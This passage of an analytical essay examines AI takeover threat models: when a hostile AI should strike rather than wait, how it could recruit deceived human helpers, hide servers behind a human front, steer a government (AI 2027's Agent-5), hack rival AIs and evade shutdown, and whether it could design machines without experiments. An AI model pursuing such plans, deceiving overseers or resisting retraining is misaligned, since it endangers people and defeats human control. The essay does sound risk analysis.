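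A longer wait makes an early strike more attractive if nothing else changes. With T at 50 years, Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI in his conversation with Cotra, the AI should strike if the yearly danger is above about 2.4%. But if chip-making is so difficult that an AI would need 50 years to master it with human help, the AI probably wouldn't have a 30% chance of managing alone. The facts that AI Impacts relies on make s smaller, which favors waiting, and also make T larger, which favors striking early.

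*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a related model in which the AI earns a steady reward until people shut it down. With a 1% chance of shutdown at each step and a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating forever is worth about 50 steps of reward. Seizing control at once is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses by fighting, so it should fight unless that loss is above about 49. But Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds and that the AI runs just as well afterwards. If the AI had only a 0.3 chance of surviving without people, seizing control would be worth at most about 30, and it should cooperate. Even if it lost nothing by fighting, it would need a better than even chance of surviving for the fight to be worthwhile.

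The formula for striking or waiting also leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that the AI strikes at some point between now and when it becomes self-sufficient. Suppose that s rises steadily from 0.3 today to 1 after ten years, as the AI learns and robots spread. When d is 0.15, the AI does best to strike after two years, with a 0.32 chance of success compared with 0.30 today. When d is 0.10, it does best to strike after five years, with a 0.38 chance. In both cases it would attack before it was self-sufficient, so people might have much less time than the simple comparison suggests.

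The formula also assumes that an attack always kills everyone. If an attack today had a 60% chance of doing so and a later one was certain to, the AI's chance of success from striking now would fall from 0.30 to 0.18, and it should wait even when d is 0.15. A precaution such as closer monitoring gives the AI a reason to strike early, because it makes waiting more dangerous, but it can also make an early strike more likely to fail.

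The formula also puts no value on peace and doesn't distinguish between ways of failing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that an AI without an easy path to takeover would have to weigh how bad failure would be and how much it could get by harmless means. If trade guaranteed the AI more than 40% of what it wanted from a takeover, it should choose trade over every option considered so far. That might well be the case for an AI with modest goals, but probably not for one that wanted the whole universe.

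The yearly danger d includes more than being switched off. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on another forum, points out that further training might change the AI's goals, which by its current goals would be about as bad as being destroyed. The developers might also replace it with a newer model. The essay concludes that the first takeover attempt could come earlier than people expect, from a weaker and less prepared AI. It also gives reasons for doubt. For example, the AI's goals might survive training, or it might learn to protect them. One commenter added that an AI only just capable of a takeover might not be very rational about when to attempt it. The AI would also have to rely on its own estimates of s and d, and both could be wrong.

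### AIs with less to lose

Dependence on people would not restrain an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, or one that is content to rule living people. An AI that ruled people could still become self-sufficient later because, as Cotra notes, it could manipulate or force some of them into building the infrastructure. People whom the AI needed would stay alive but might not be free. As a reader of *The AI apocalypse myth* remarked, people depend on animals and keep many of them as livestock. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might enslave people, and argues that a patient one would give them food, healthcare and education to the extent that these made them more productive.

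An AI's dependence on human workers would give it no reason to look after people whose work it did not need. It could kill a large part of humanity and keep alive those who run the power grid and the chip plants, along with the people who feed and supply them. The number of people it needed would determine how much this dependence protected everyone else.

An AI might also fail to foresee the danger to itself. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* worried about systems capable enough to do great harm but not to avoid harming themselves, and compared the result to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this reader's example, an AI playing the part of a villain seizes a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, with dire consequences for people. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right engineers, but nobody is left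 to answer.

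## The view that an AI would need people and could get them

Several writers expect a hostile AI to avoid that ending by keeping the engineers alive and employed. They accept that it would depend on people, perhaps for years, but doubt that this would protect anyone, because people routinely work for employers they know little about. *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, from MIRI, the institute that Soares leads, gives a mild version of this view. MIRI expects any period in which a superintelligence needs people to be brief. Businesses and governments have economic reasons to hand infrastructure over to AI anyway, and a superintelligence could pay people to build whatever it still lacked, or manipulate them into building it. Other writers think a superintelligence would succeed even if it needed people for a long time.

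### A superintelligence without new technology

Sceptics often dismiss stories like Yudkowsky's because the technology in them sounds like magic. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, left that technology out to see what people would object to instead. He asked his Twitter followers to imagine a superintelligence that was loose on the internet, thought much faster than people, could copy itself wherever it found computers, and aimed to kill everyone. It could not make itself smarter, do fundamental science or invent anything truly new, which ruled out nanotechnology and mind control. Its plan also had to be simple enough for an ordinary person to understand.

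Mowshowitz thought the AI would obviously win anyway. He split the plan into ten steps and ran a poll on each, telling people to assume that the earlier steps had worked. Respondents could say that the step would work (above 90% likely), probably would, or probably wouldn't, or they could skip to the results.

| Step | How people answered |
|---|---|
| 1. Get resources, including a lot of money | Few doubted it |
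| 2. Get people to do things, for money or other reasons | Even fewer doubted it |
| 3. Accomplish things in the world | Much the same as step 1 |
| 4. Stop other superintelligences from existing | 43.7% said yes, 48.6% said no |
| 5. Accumulate more power | Clearly more doubt than on the first three |
| 6. Repeat the earlier steps as needed | Doubt rose sharply again, to about 30% |
| 7. Survive being noticed, because people don't shut down the internet and ban computers | About 30% expected failure |
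| 8. Have its human allies take control | A modest majority expected success |
| 9. Do whatever it wants, including automating infrastructure | About 30% expected failure |
| 10. Kill everyone | About a third expected failure |

In a final poll on the whole plan, 34.1% thought the AI was more likely than not to succeed and 49.1% thought it wasn't.

The voters were self-selected followers of one writer on AI. Mowshowitz acknowledges that such a sample is a poor guide to what the public thinks, but he believes it can show which steps people find hardest to accept. Even that needs some care, because people gave nearly the same answers to steps 1 and 3, and he suspects that they weren't really assuming the earlier steps had worked.

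The polls suggest that the doubters were mostly the same people throughout. If 30% had doubted each of the last five steps independently, only about 17% would have accepted all five, and about 7% would have accepted step 4 too. Yet 34.1% favoured the AI overall. Mowshowitz concludes that about 30% of the voters rejected nearly everything after step 5, and that most of the other sceptics must have objected to step 4.

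He considers step 4 the only real point of dispute. Other superintelligences could fight back on equal terms, but if the AI can prevent them from existing, it hardly matters how long the rest of the plan takes. He thinks the other steps follow from what a superintelligence is. People already make money, hire staff and occasionally seize countries, so in his view anyone who doubts a superintelligence could do the same has not accepted that it is smarter than people.

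But a voter could reasonably vote against the plan without having a main objection, since giving every step a 90% chance would give the whole plan only about 35%. Mowshowitz would reply that the steps are closely linked, because an AI good enough for one is probably good enough for the next. That is plausible for making money and hiring people. But step 7 depends on how governments and the public react, and a voter could accept that the AI is brilliant and still expect them to shut it down.

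### Winning by numbers

Mowshowitz still assumes an AI much smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, drops that assumption too. He imagines AIs that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, and no more. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that they are working together to overthrow humanity.

His main point is that there would be very many of them. Drawing on a report by Cotra, he supposes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, while running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Whoever trained it could use the same computers to run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce about 6% the size of the world's working-age population and more than a thousand times the size of Google's staff. The copies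 could then earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies on each computer.

The estimate is rough, but even a large error would not undermine the argument. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would still be about 3 million of them, more than all the active and reserve members of the American armed forces. A more serious problem is that if a company suddenly gained 300 million employees, it would struggle to give them useful work, and most of their inventions would have to be built and tested before anyone could sell them.

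Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by asking how people would feel about a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry. The AIs could operate robots and military equipment remotely, and they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises, for example that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends better.

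People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". A human ally could buy the property and rent the servers, and the authorities would see only a business owned by a person. The AIs could also stay on a company's own servers and pretend to do its work. They could then use their base to earn money, recruit more people and build weapons, until other countries hesitated to attack the base, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

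Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AIs small might not help much. If most of the world's computers were running other things, a single escaped AI could hack or rent some of them, make a few copies of itself and grow from there with little competition. To outsiders, this might look like a few people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

This argument shows how AIs could get human help, but they would still need it. Three hundred million remote workers could not replace a transformer at a power station. They would have to persuade someone to do it or have a robot there, and people would have to make the first robots.

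### One country first

Karnofsky mentions that AIs might make a deal with a government for protection. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the AI's plan centres on controlling a government. The AI gains control of one country with the help of people there, builds a robot industry in it and then attacks the rest of the world. The essay is for readers who think nanotechnology and vast superintelligence are both unlikely, and its scenario uses neither.

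The AI starts with one country because different governments would require different methods, which would be hard to carry out at the same time. A secret adviser to a dictator might be enough in North Korea, while the United States would require a politician who could win elections. The essay considers it unlikely that anyone would put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who run them are very cautious and would fear hacking. An AI that already controlled the government would not need their trust in the same way.

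The AI then has people and robots build more robots, including humanoid ones that can operate machinery designed for people. Chip plants are the hardest part. The essay suggests that the build-up might take about a year and would have to reach a size comparable to the world economy, with much of it hidden underground.

To grow that fast, an industry that began at a thousandth of the size of the world economy would have to double about every five weeks. It would also need steel, machine tools and fuel in quantities that foreign governments could hardly miss. The essay concedes that the industry could be difficult to hide, and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack during this stage. The scenario could still work if the build-up took ten years, but only if other governments had some reason to leave the country alone.

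### Getting people to build the infrastructure

In *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), an online essay, the AI starts as an adviser to the company that runs it instead of taking over a country. It steadily supplies the company with advances, and the company keeps the AI secret to stay ahead of its rivals. Before long the company is selling useful robots, and competition or war pushes every major power to automate. Governments that were automating too would have less reason to interfere with one another. The title refers to the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment while showing technicians normal readings.

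The essay treats automating the economy, rather than killing people, as the hard part of the plan. One reader remarked that people would be happy to help with the automation.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story in much more detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote it as a forecast, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year for AI to match humans' general abilities, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

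In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses an AI called Agent-4 to do its research. Agent-4's goals differ from the company's, and it plans to design a successor loyal to Agent-4. The safety team finds signs of this and a whistleblower tells the press, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds its successor, Agent-5.

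Agent-5 could probably attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still manage to "pull the plug", so it chooses ordinary politics instead. It gives officials excellent advice, trades favours between them and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. Senior politicians and military leaders come to rely on it for hours a day. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

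The government then has the AI industrialise the country and build large numbers of robots. According to the summary of AI 2027, getting people to deploy the AI so widely is not very difficult, because they wanted to anyway. Once there are enough robots, in mid-2030, the AI kills everyone.

Agent-5 needs far more help than the AI in Yudkowsky's email scenario, but it doesn't have to recruit anyone in secret. Its helpers know they are working with an AI and believe it is on their side, so even those who run the country help it unwittingly. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the story easier to believe than one in which an AI can talk anybody into anything. The outcome also depends heavily on people's choices. In the scenario's second ending, which begins at the same committee meeting,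 OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

### Rival AIs

Nearly half of the voters in Mowshowitz's poll doubted that one superintelligence could stop others from existing. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, develops a version of that doubt in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He complains that the leading AI in the AI 2027 story gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Yet in the same story, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in people's buildings by then.

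He applies the same reasoning to hacking and persuasion. If everyone has AIs that can find bugs, programmers can fix the bugs in their software before releasing it. A person facing a brilliant manipulator could check its claims with a slightly less brilliant AI of their own. These defences would not have to be perfect. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

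Buterin says this would work only if local authorities that the leading AI didn't control ran physical security, the AI couldn't hack all of their defences at once, and it hadn't persuaded people that defending themselves was pointless. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than many experts are.

One reply is that in *AI 2027* the best AIs have already joined forces by the time of the attack. People would ask members of that coalition to design their defences, and the AIs could design bad ones. This is a good answer within the story, but it doesn't show how likely such a coalition is.

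Karnofsky also thinks that a balance of power would be little help if AIs were willing to cooperate against people, since the total strength of each side would then be what mattered. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggests two ways AIs might end up cooperating. The leading AI could secretly hack its rivals and make them loyal to itself, while their owners still believed they had separate systems. Or the AIs could strike a bargain, if they were better at making credible promises to one another than to people.

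Hacking is the more convincing of the two, because it doesn't require the AIs to agree on anything. It would be easier if companies let similar AIs handle their security, and harder if they kept some systems offline or used several different AIs to check each other. The OpenAI agents that coordinated their cheating show that AIs can work together when they face the same problem, but they are weaker evidence about AIs that want different things.

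Such AIs would have trouble agreeing to get rid of people. Suppose two of them each have 40% of the world's power and people have the other 20%. Either AI could beat the other by siding with people. If they got rid of people first, each would face an equal with no possible ally. So each has some reason to keep people around, and perhaps to warn them about the other's plans. But if one AI grew to 60%, it could beat everyone else combined and would no longer need an ally, so the rivalry would stop protecting people.

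Mowshowitz is right that rival AIs would make the contest a fair fight, but people could still lose it. The outcome would also depend on what the rivals wanted. An AI that defeated a hostile one might itself take over. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people starve in a world of competing machines although nobody set out to kill them.

### Exposure while people are still needed

An AI that needed people's help for years could be caught during that time. Mowshowitz doesn't think getting caught would matter much. If people discovered a superintelligence gathering money and power online, he expects them to argue about it. Some companies would profit from it, and it would use its money and skill to influence the debate. Even if most people wanted to shut it down, he says, there would be no central machine to switch off, and chasing its copies from one computer to the next would fail.

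The essay on robotic infrastructure is much less confident about that last point. It assumes that an AI without nanotechnology would depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from the power supply. Both views could be right at different times. People could probably shut down an AI that ran in a few known buildings, if they agreed to do it. Once it had spread through the economy, they would also have to give up much of what they had come to rely on to shut it down.

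Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people avoid hopeless attacks on the government and then join together quickly when they see a chance to win. In his scenario, companies catch a few AIs misbehaving, but the rest mostly do their jobs, and the number of AIs keeps growing.

The AI's risk of exposure depends heavily on what its helpers know. If it had 1,000 willing helpers, and each had a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them did so that year. Agent-5 largely avoids this risk because the people building its robots are making only what the government ordered, so neither they nor factory inspectors would see anything to report.

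Evidence about its goals could expose such an AI. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds some, but the committee decides that it is inconclusive. The objection that an AI would be exposed is therefore strongest against plans that need secret factories or many accomplices, and weaker against an AI that works in the open. In that case, people's safety would depend on whether they could tell what the AI's goals were, and whether they would stop using something profitable before they were certain.

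### How far power compounds

Mowshowitz's plan assumes that each gain makes the next one easier, because money buys helpers and helpers bring in more money. Ambitious people have tried this throughout history, and most have stalled. He thinks this is because people die, have only a few skills and can be in only one place at a time. An AI with thousands of copies would escape these limits. He admits, though, that it is puzzling that people so rarely exploit the many weaknesses of modern society. One reader replied that a theory that cannot explain this has a giant hole in it, which might also undermine its predictions about AI.

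Part of the explanation may be that power attracts opposition. A company that threatens governments has far more enemies than a small business does, and they can freeze its accounts or seize its property. In *Superintelligence 8*, the notes and discussion of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another answered that people would close the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, before letting one trader become so dominant.

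Even very fast growth would leave some time for this. An AI that started with $1 million and doubled its money every month would have a trillion dollars after 20 months. It would need almost seven more months to reach $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. During those months the AI would be very hard to overlook. It would also find it hard to keep doubling its money, because a growing share would have to come from people who could refuse to deal with it.

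In the same discussion, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Human ancestors had growing brains for a long time without dominating the planet. Davis asks whether a superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant does to mice, rather than as people do to mice. An elephant is much bigger and smarter than a mouse, but mice still live all around it.

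An AI might get past these limits by making itself useful to the people who could enforce them. Governments are unlikely to freeze the accounts of a system that advises their ministers, runs their defence research and pays for their welfare programmes. Agent-5 doesn't need to own much as long as people follow its advice about what they own. Its influence could therefore grow without an obvious transfer of wealth that would alert people.

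Physical work is harder to speed up this way. Friendly officials can approve a chip plant in a day, but somebody still has to build it, and the first robots have to come from factories that people run. An AI with the full support of a rich country could move faster than any hidden project, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. People would have more time to notice a problem, though the delays alone would give the builders no reason to stop.

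## How much an AI could work out without experiments

People usually find out by experiment whether a new technology works, and they run nearly all the laboratories, so an AI that could replace experiments with thought would need much less from them. Even an AI with a rich country's support would save years if it knew from the start exactly what to build. Yudkowsky's plan, in which a stranger mixes molecules that an AI has designed, depends on a one-shot design, one that has to work the first time anyone builds it.

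### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky made his best-known case for the power of thought in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, one star every second starts to become exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people read the changes as binary digits. The flickering stops after 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a picture. After years of study, the two main theories are that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Ten years later a second picture starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory.

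People eventually conclude that the senders are rather stupid aliens who live very slowly and are running humanity's universe as a simulation. They persuade the aliens to give them internet access, then get an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials, which gives them nanotechnology in the aliens' world. The whole operation takes half a billion years of human time and three days of the aliens'. The story likens humanity to a superintelligence and the aliens to its developers.

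Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the data he had. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would seriously consider Einstein's.

The story is less extreme than this claim. The people in it cannot settle on a theory until they get more data. They also read some of the aliens' physics papers before they design their nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky says they learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did.

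### When two theories predict the same picture

Yudkowsky accepts that even a perfect reasoner can learn only so much from data. On average, each additional bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows why. To compare Einstein's theory with Newton's, an AI would calculate

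odds after seeing the data = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if Einstein is right, divided by the probability of the same data if Newton is right. If both theories predict the same pixels, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. An AI that started at 1,000 to 1 against Einstein would finish at 1,000 to 1 against him, however long it thought.

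The two theories make slightly different predictions about a sunlit apple. According to general relativity, light leaving the sun loses a little energy to the sun's gravity, which stretches its wavelength by about 2 parts in a million, or roughly a thousandth of a nanometre for green light. An ordinary webcam records only the brightness of red, green and blue light, typically in 256 steps each. If the green sensor's response changed by 1% per nanometre, the stretching would change the recorded brightness by about 1 part in 90,000. The smallest step the camera can record is about 350 times larger, so nearly every pixel would be the same under either theory.

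A superintelligence might still add up many tiny differences, but only if each frame is a separate piece of evidence. If each frame then favoured Einstein's theory by a factor of 1.00001, about 690,000 frames, or a little over six hours of webcam video, would overcome odds of 1,000 to 1. But an AI that didn't know the sensor's exact response could explain the differences just as well by supposing that the sensor was slightly unusual. The sensor would be equally unusual in every frame, so more video wouldn't help.

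A computational physicist raised similar problems in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder than that. On video they would fall side by side without visibly moving closer, which would look like evidence against the theory. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, but he needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and an apparatus shielded from the wind.

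The physicist also showed his readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and asked them to work out how an AI might derive general relativity from the two pictures. He then revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

### Simplicity and other evidence

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the starting odds unchanged, and a superintelligence could base those odds on simplicity. One idealised method halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the lengths of general relativity and Newton's theory differed by ten bits, the odds would start at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter theory. One of the physicist's readers suggested that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that found curved spaces as natural as flat ones. The physicist answered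 that general relativity looked natural to Einstein because he already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, which earlier experiments had revealed.

Other readers pointed out that a picture of an apple contains evidence about much more than gravity, because the laws of physics have to allow for apples and for somebody who could build a camera. This would help the AI, but besides the laws, it would also have to infer that it was looking through a camera, on a planet of a certain size, at a kind of fruit. These details take far more bits to describe than the laws do. An AI looking for the simplest overall explanation might even choose the wrong laws because they made the pixels easier to explain.

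Yudkowsky may well be right that an AI watching through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis, since mathematicians had described curved spaces before Einstein needed them. But an AI planning a takeover would need to know which of its hypotheses were true. It could learn general relativity from a textbook, so limiting it to a webcam is unrealistic, but no textbook describes how machines that nobody has ever made would behave.

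### Designing a machine that works first time

For such machines, the AI's main difficulty might be calculation rather than missing information. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter at the scale of molecules, so the behaviour of a new molecule should follow from them, but calculating it exactly is much harder. Even if each of the 28 electrons in the basic unit of a salt crystal could occupy only ten positions in each direction, an exact quantum description of them would need 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them by experiment.

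The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* (2023) applied this to Yudkowsky's plan. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works first time, because other people have already tested every component. Nobody has a stock of tested components for nanomachines. Living cells could provide some, but it would take a lot of research to make cells form a network that could run software and communicate with an AI. The post concluded that an AI would need first-rate laboratories to run experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. It predicted that this would remain true for at least several more years.

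One commenter brought up AlphaFold 2 again and added that the AI would not need to understand proteins in general, because it could pick the few that fold in especially predictable ways. This point is strong because a designer can avoid problems that a scientist has to solve. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of protein shapes that people had found by experiment, and no such database exists for a new kind of machine.

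Another commenter thought that existing approximations were good enough to be worrying, and that the AI would need detailed physics only for the basic parts of its design. Electronics engineers, for example, simulate the flow of charge inside a transistor, then use a much simpler model of the transistor to design the circuit.

Someone who runs a molecular nanotechnology company was less hopeful, because in their experience laboratory results rarely match even simulations that take weeks to run. They said that accurately simulating the relevant reactions would require a method whose running time grows with the seventh power of the system's size. If such a calculation took an hour for 10 particles, it would take about 11 billion years for 1,000. Faster methods exist, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences that determine what happens. A critic replied that these limits apply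 to the methods people have, and that a superintelligence might find better ones.

Better methods would not help much with chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow quickly. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Predicting one more bounce would take a measurement five times as precise, which thought alone cannot supply. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the same argument could be made about people, who still carry out plans. Engineers look for designs in which the unpredictable details don't matter. For example, nobody can predict how water will swirl inside a pipe, but the pipe still delivers it to the tap. The post on nanobots agrees, but argues that finding such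 designs for molecular machines would take many experiments, as it did for transistors.

### An attempt with diamond

A few scientists have tried to build something like the machines Yudkowsky has in mind. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas, who designed the artificial blood cell mentioned earlier, and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They wanted to assemble objects from diamond-like material a few atoms at a time, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

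The first step was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and take the tool away without pulling them off. The better of two tools failed four times out of five in an early simulation but worked every time in a later, more advanced one.

Nobody found out which simulation was right. The project had one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. His group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface, so they couldn't have told whether the atoms had landed in the right place. They moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and made a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. When asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty said that people were a "long, long, loooong way" from it.

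This was a small project with little money, so its failure is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. An AI that had read everything about microscopes might have started with silicon, or with DNA, which scientists can already fold into boxes and simple robots. The conflicting simulations are a bigger problem for the idea of a one-shot design. A superintelligence would have better simulations, but it would still need some way to know when to trust them.

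### How long inventions take

*Contra EY*, a reply to *AGI Ruin* from 2022, uses history to estimate how long the experiments might take. People have sometimes built impressive things very quickly. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter plane in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But both built on decades of earlier work. Technologies without such a foundation took much longer:

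| Technology | Period measured | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | From the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | From an early prototype to the first sinking of a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | From Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | From first synthesis to mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | From experiments to commercial lighting | At least 30 |

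The essay therefore predicts that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people, because people would have to do the physical work of its research.

These periods are a poor measure of how much experimenting each invention needed. For most of the 40 years before Hiroshima, nobody was trying to build a bomb. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, and the bomb followed in less than seven years. An AI might also need only one working prototype, and the Wright brothers took four years to build theirs.

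Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same problem in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on their book's website. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, most of which is then spent shopping. Similarly, an AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would spend most of its time waiting for experimental results.

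Some argue that a superintelligence held up by experiments would find ways to wait less. Suppose a project takes people 30 years, including six spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thought instantly would still need six years. If it could also get by with a tenth of the experiments, it would need about seven months. The disagreement is therefore more about how many experiments an AI could skip than about how fast it could think.

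### Getting by with fewer experiments

Sometimes the answer is already in old data. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory long before Einstein explained it, so Yudkowsky and Soares think careful reasoners could have accepted general relativity without waiting for the eclipse observations of 1919. An AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests at once, or combine several tests in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. Space engineers already do something like this. They can't easily repair a probe after launch, so they spend a long time getting it right and fit in as many instruments as they can.

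An AI could also build something that works whichever theory is true. Engineers did this with the GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't. This is easy with one uncertain question, but 20 independent yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers, and building a separate device for each would be impractical.

Designing a working machine without experiments is much easier if the AI can provide a backup for each part. A machine with 100 essential parts, each with a 95% chance of working, has only about a 0.6% chance of working as a whole. If the AI included two versions of every part and needed only one of each to work, the chance would rise to about 78%. Alternatively, it could order 500 different versions of the original machine and have about a 95% chance that at least one worked.

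These figures assume that the failures are unrelated. Backups protect against bad luck and small errors, but if the AI had misunderstood a force that affected every part, the backups would fail along with the originals. The post on nanobots similarly argues that even 10,000 parallel attempts would probably fail because the necessary data doesn't exist yet.

A defender of the plan in the same discussion suggested building the experiments into the machine. The first device could try out variations by itself and keep those that worked, so nobody would have to report back to the AI after each test. People would have very little to do after the first step. But it would be hard to design, without a trial run, a first device that could make things, measure them and correct its own mistakes.

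Pure thought has sometimes been a good guide to what is possible. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a similar example from 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit in a speck of dust. He used DNA as evidence that such dense storage was possible, and memory cards have since come within a factor of about 60 of his figure. In both cases people still had to do decades of practical work. For example, Tsiolkovsky's equation showed which fuels were powerful enough, but not how to build an engine that could burn them without exploding.

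Nobody has a good estimate of how much of that work a superintelligence could skip. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be for them. It suggests choosing one technology, assuming the number and abilities of the AIs working on it, and estimating how long they would take. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Epoch AI found only one public study of this kind, on solar power.

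### Mathematics, medicine and automated laboratories

AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and have since settled major open problems by reasoning alone. Earlier, in 2022, AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system, found ways to multiply certain small tables of numbers with fewer multiplications than any previous method, though people had worked on the problem for decades. In the dispute about simulation, this supports those who say that the best known method is a poor guide to what a superintelligence could find. Such savings have a limit, though, because any method has to write out the full answer, which is a million numbers when multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each.

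But mathematicians don't need a laboratory. An AI can check a proof on a computer and, if the proof fails, try again within minutes. Success in mathematics shows that AIs can solve very hard problems when all the information is available, but it is much weaker evidence that they can solve problems where some of it is missing.

In medicine, by contrast, AI can help to find a drug, but people still have to take it before anyone can tell how well it works. In 2025 Insilico Medicine and its collaborators published the results of a small Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The larger trials that normally follow take several years.

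A hostile AI might not face delays as long as those in drug trials, which are slow partly because the disease develops slowly and regulators want evidence from many patients. An AI testing parts for its own machines could accept more failures and might see them within seconds. Its experiments could be much faster than a drug trial but still require a laboratory.

That laboratory might not need many people. The developers of one machine say that it has made medicines from DNA code sent by email, without human intervention, and that it does in a day or two what used to take weeks or months. But making known products is only part of research. In most laboratories, people still order supplies, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why an experiment failed, for example because a colleague contaminated the sample. An AI could give the instructions for much of this work, but it would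 need people in the laboratory to carry them out until robots could.

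## How many people the machines would still need

Laboratory staff are a tiny part of the workforce behind AI. Other people mine the raw materials, make the chips and repair the power lines, and even with no research left to do, an AI would stop working without them. Writers on AI risk disagree about how many of these people an AI needs and for how long.

### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed testing whether AIs still need humans by asking whether a population of them could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

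To pass, the AIs would need robots to take over the repairs, mining, chip-making and power supply that people handle now. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so more copies fit on the same chips, but then they would have to build more hardware. Cotra adds that in the long run they would need substitutes for scarce materials, and ways to cope with their own pollution and with rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

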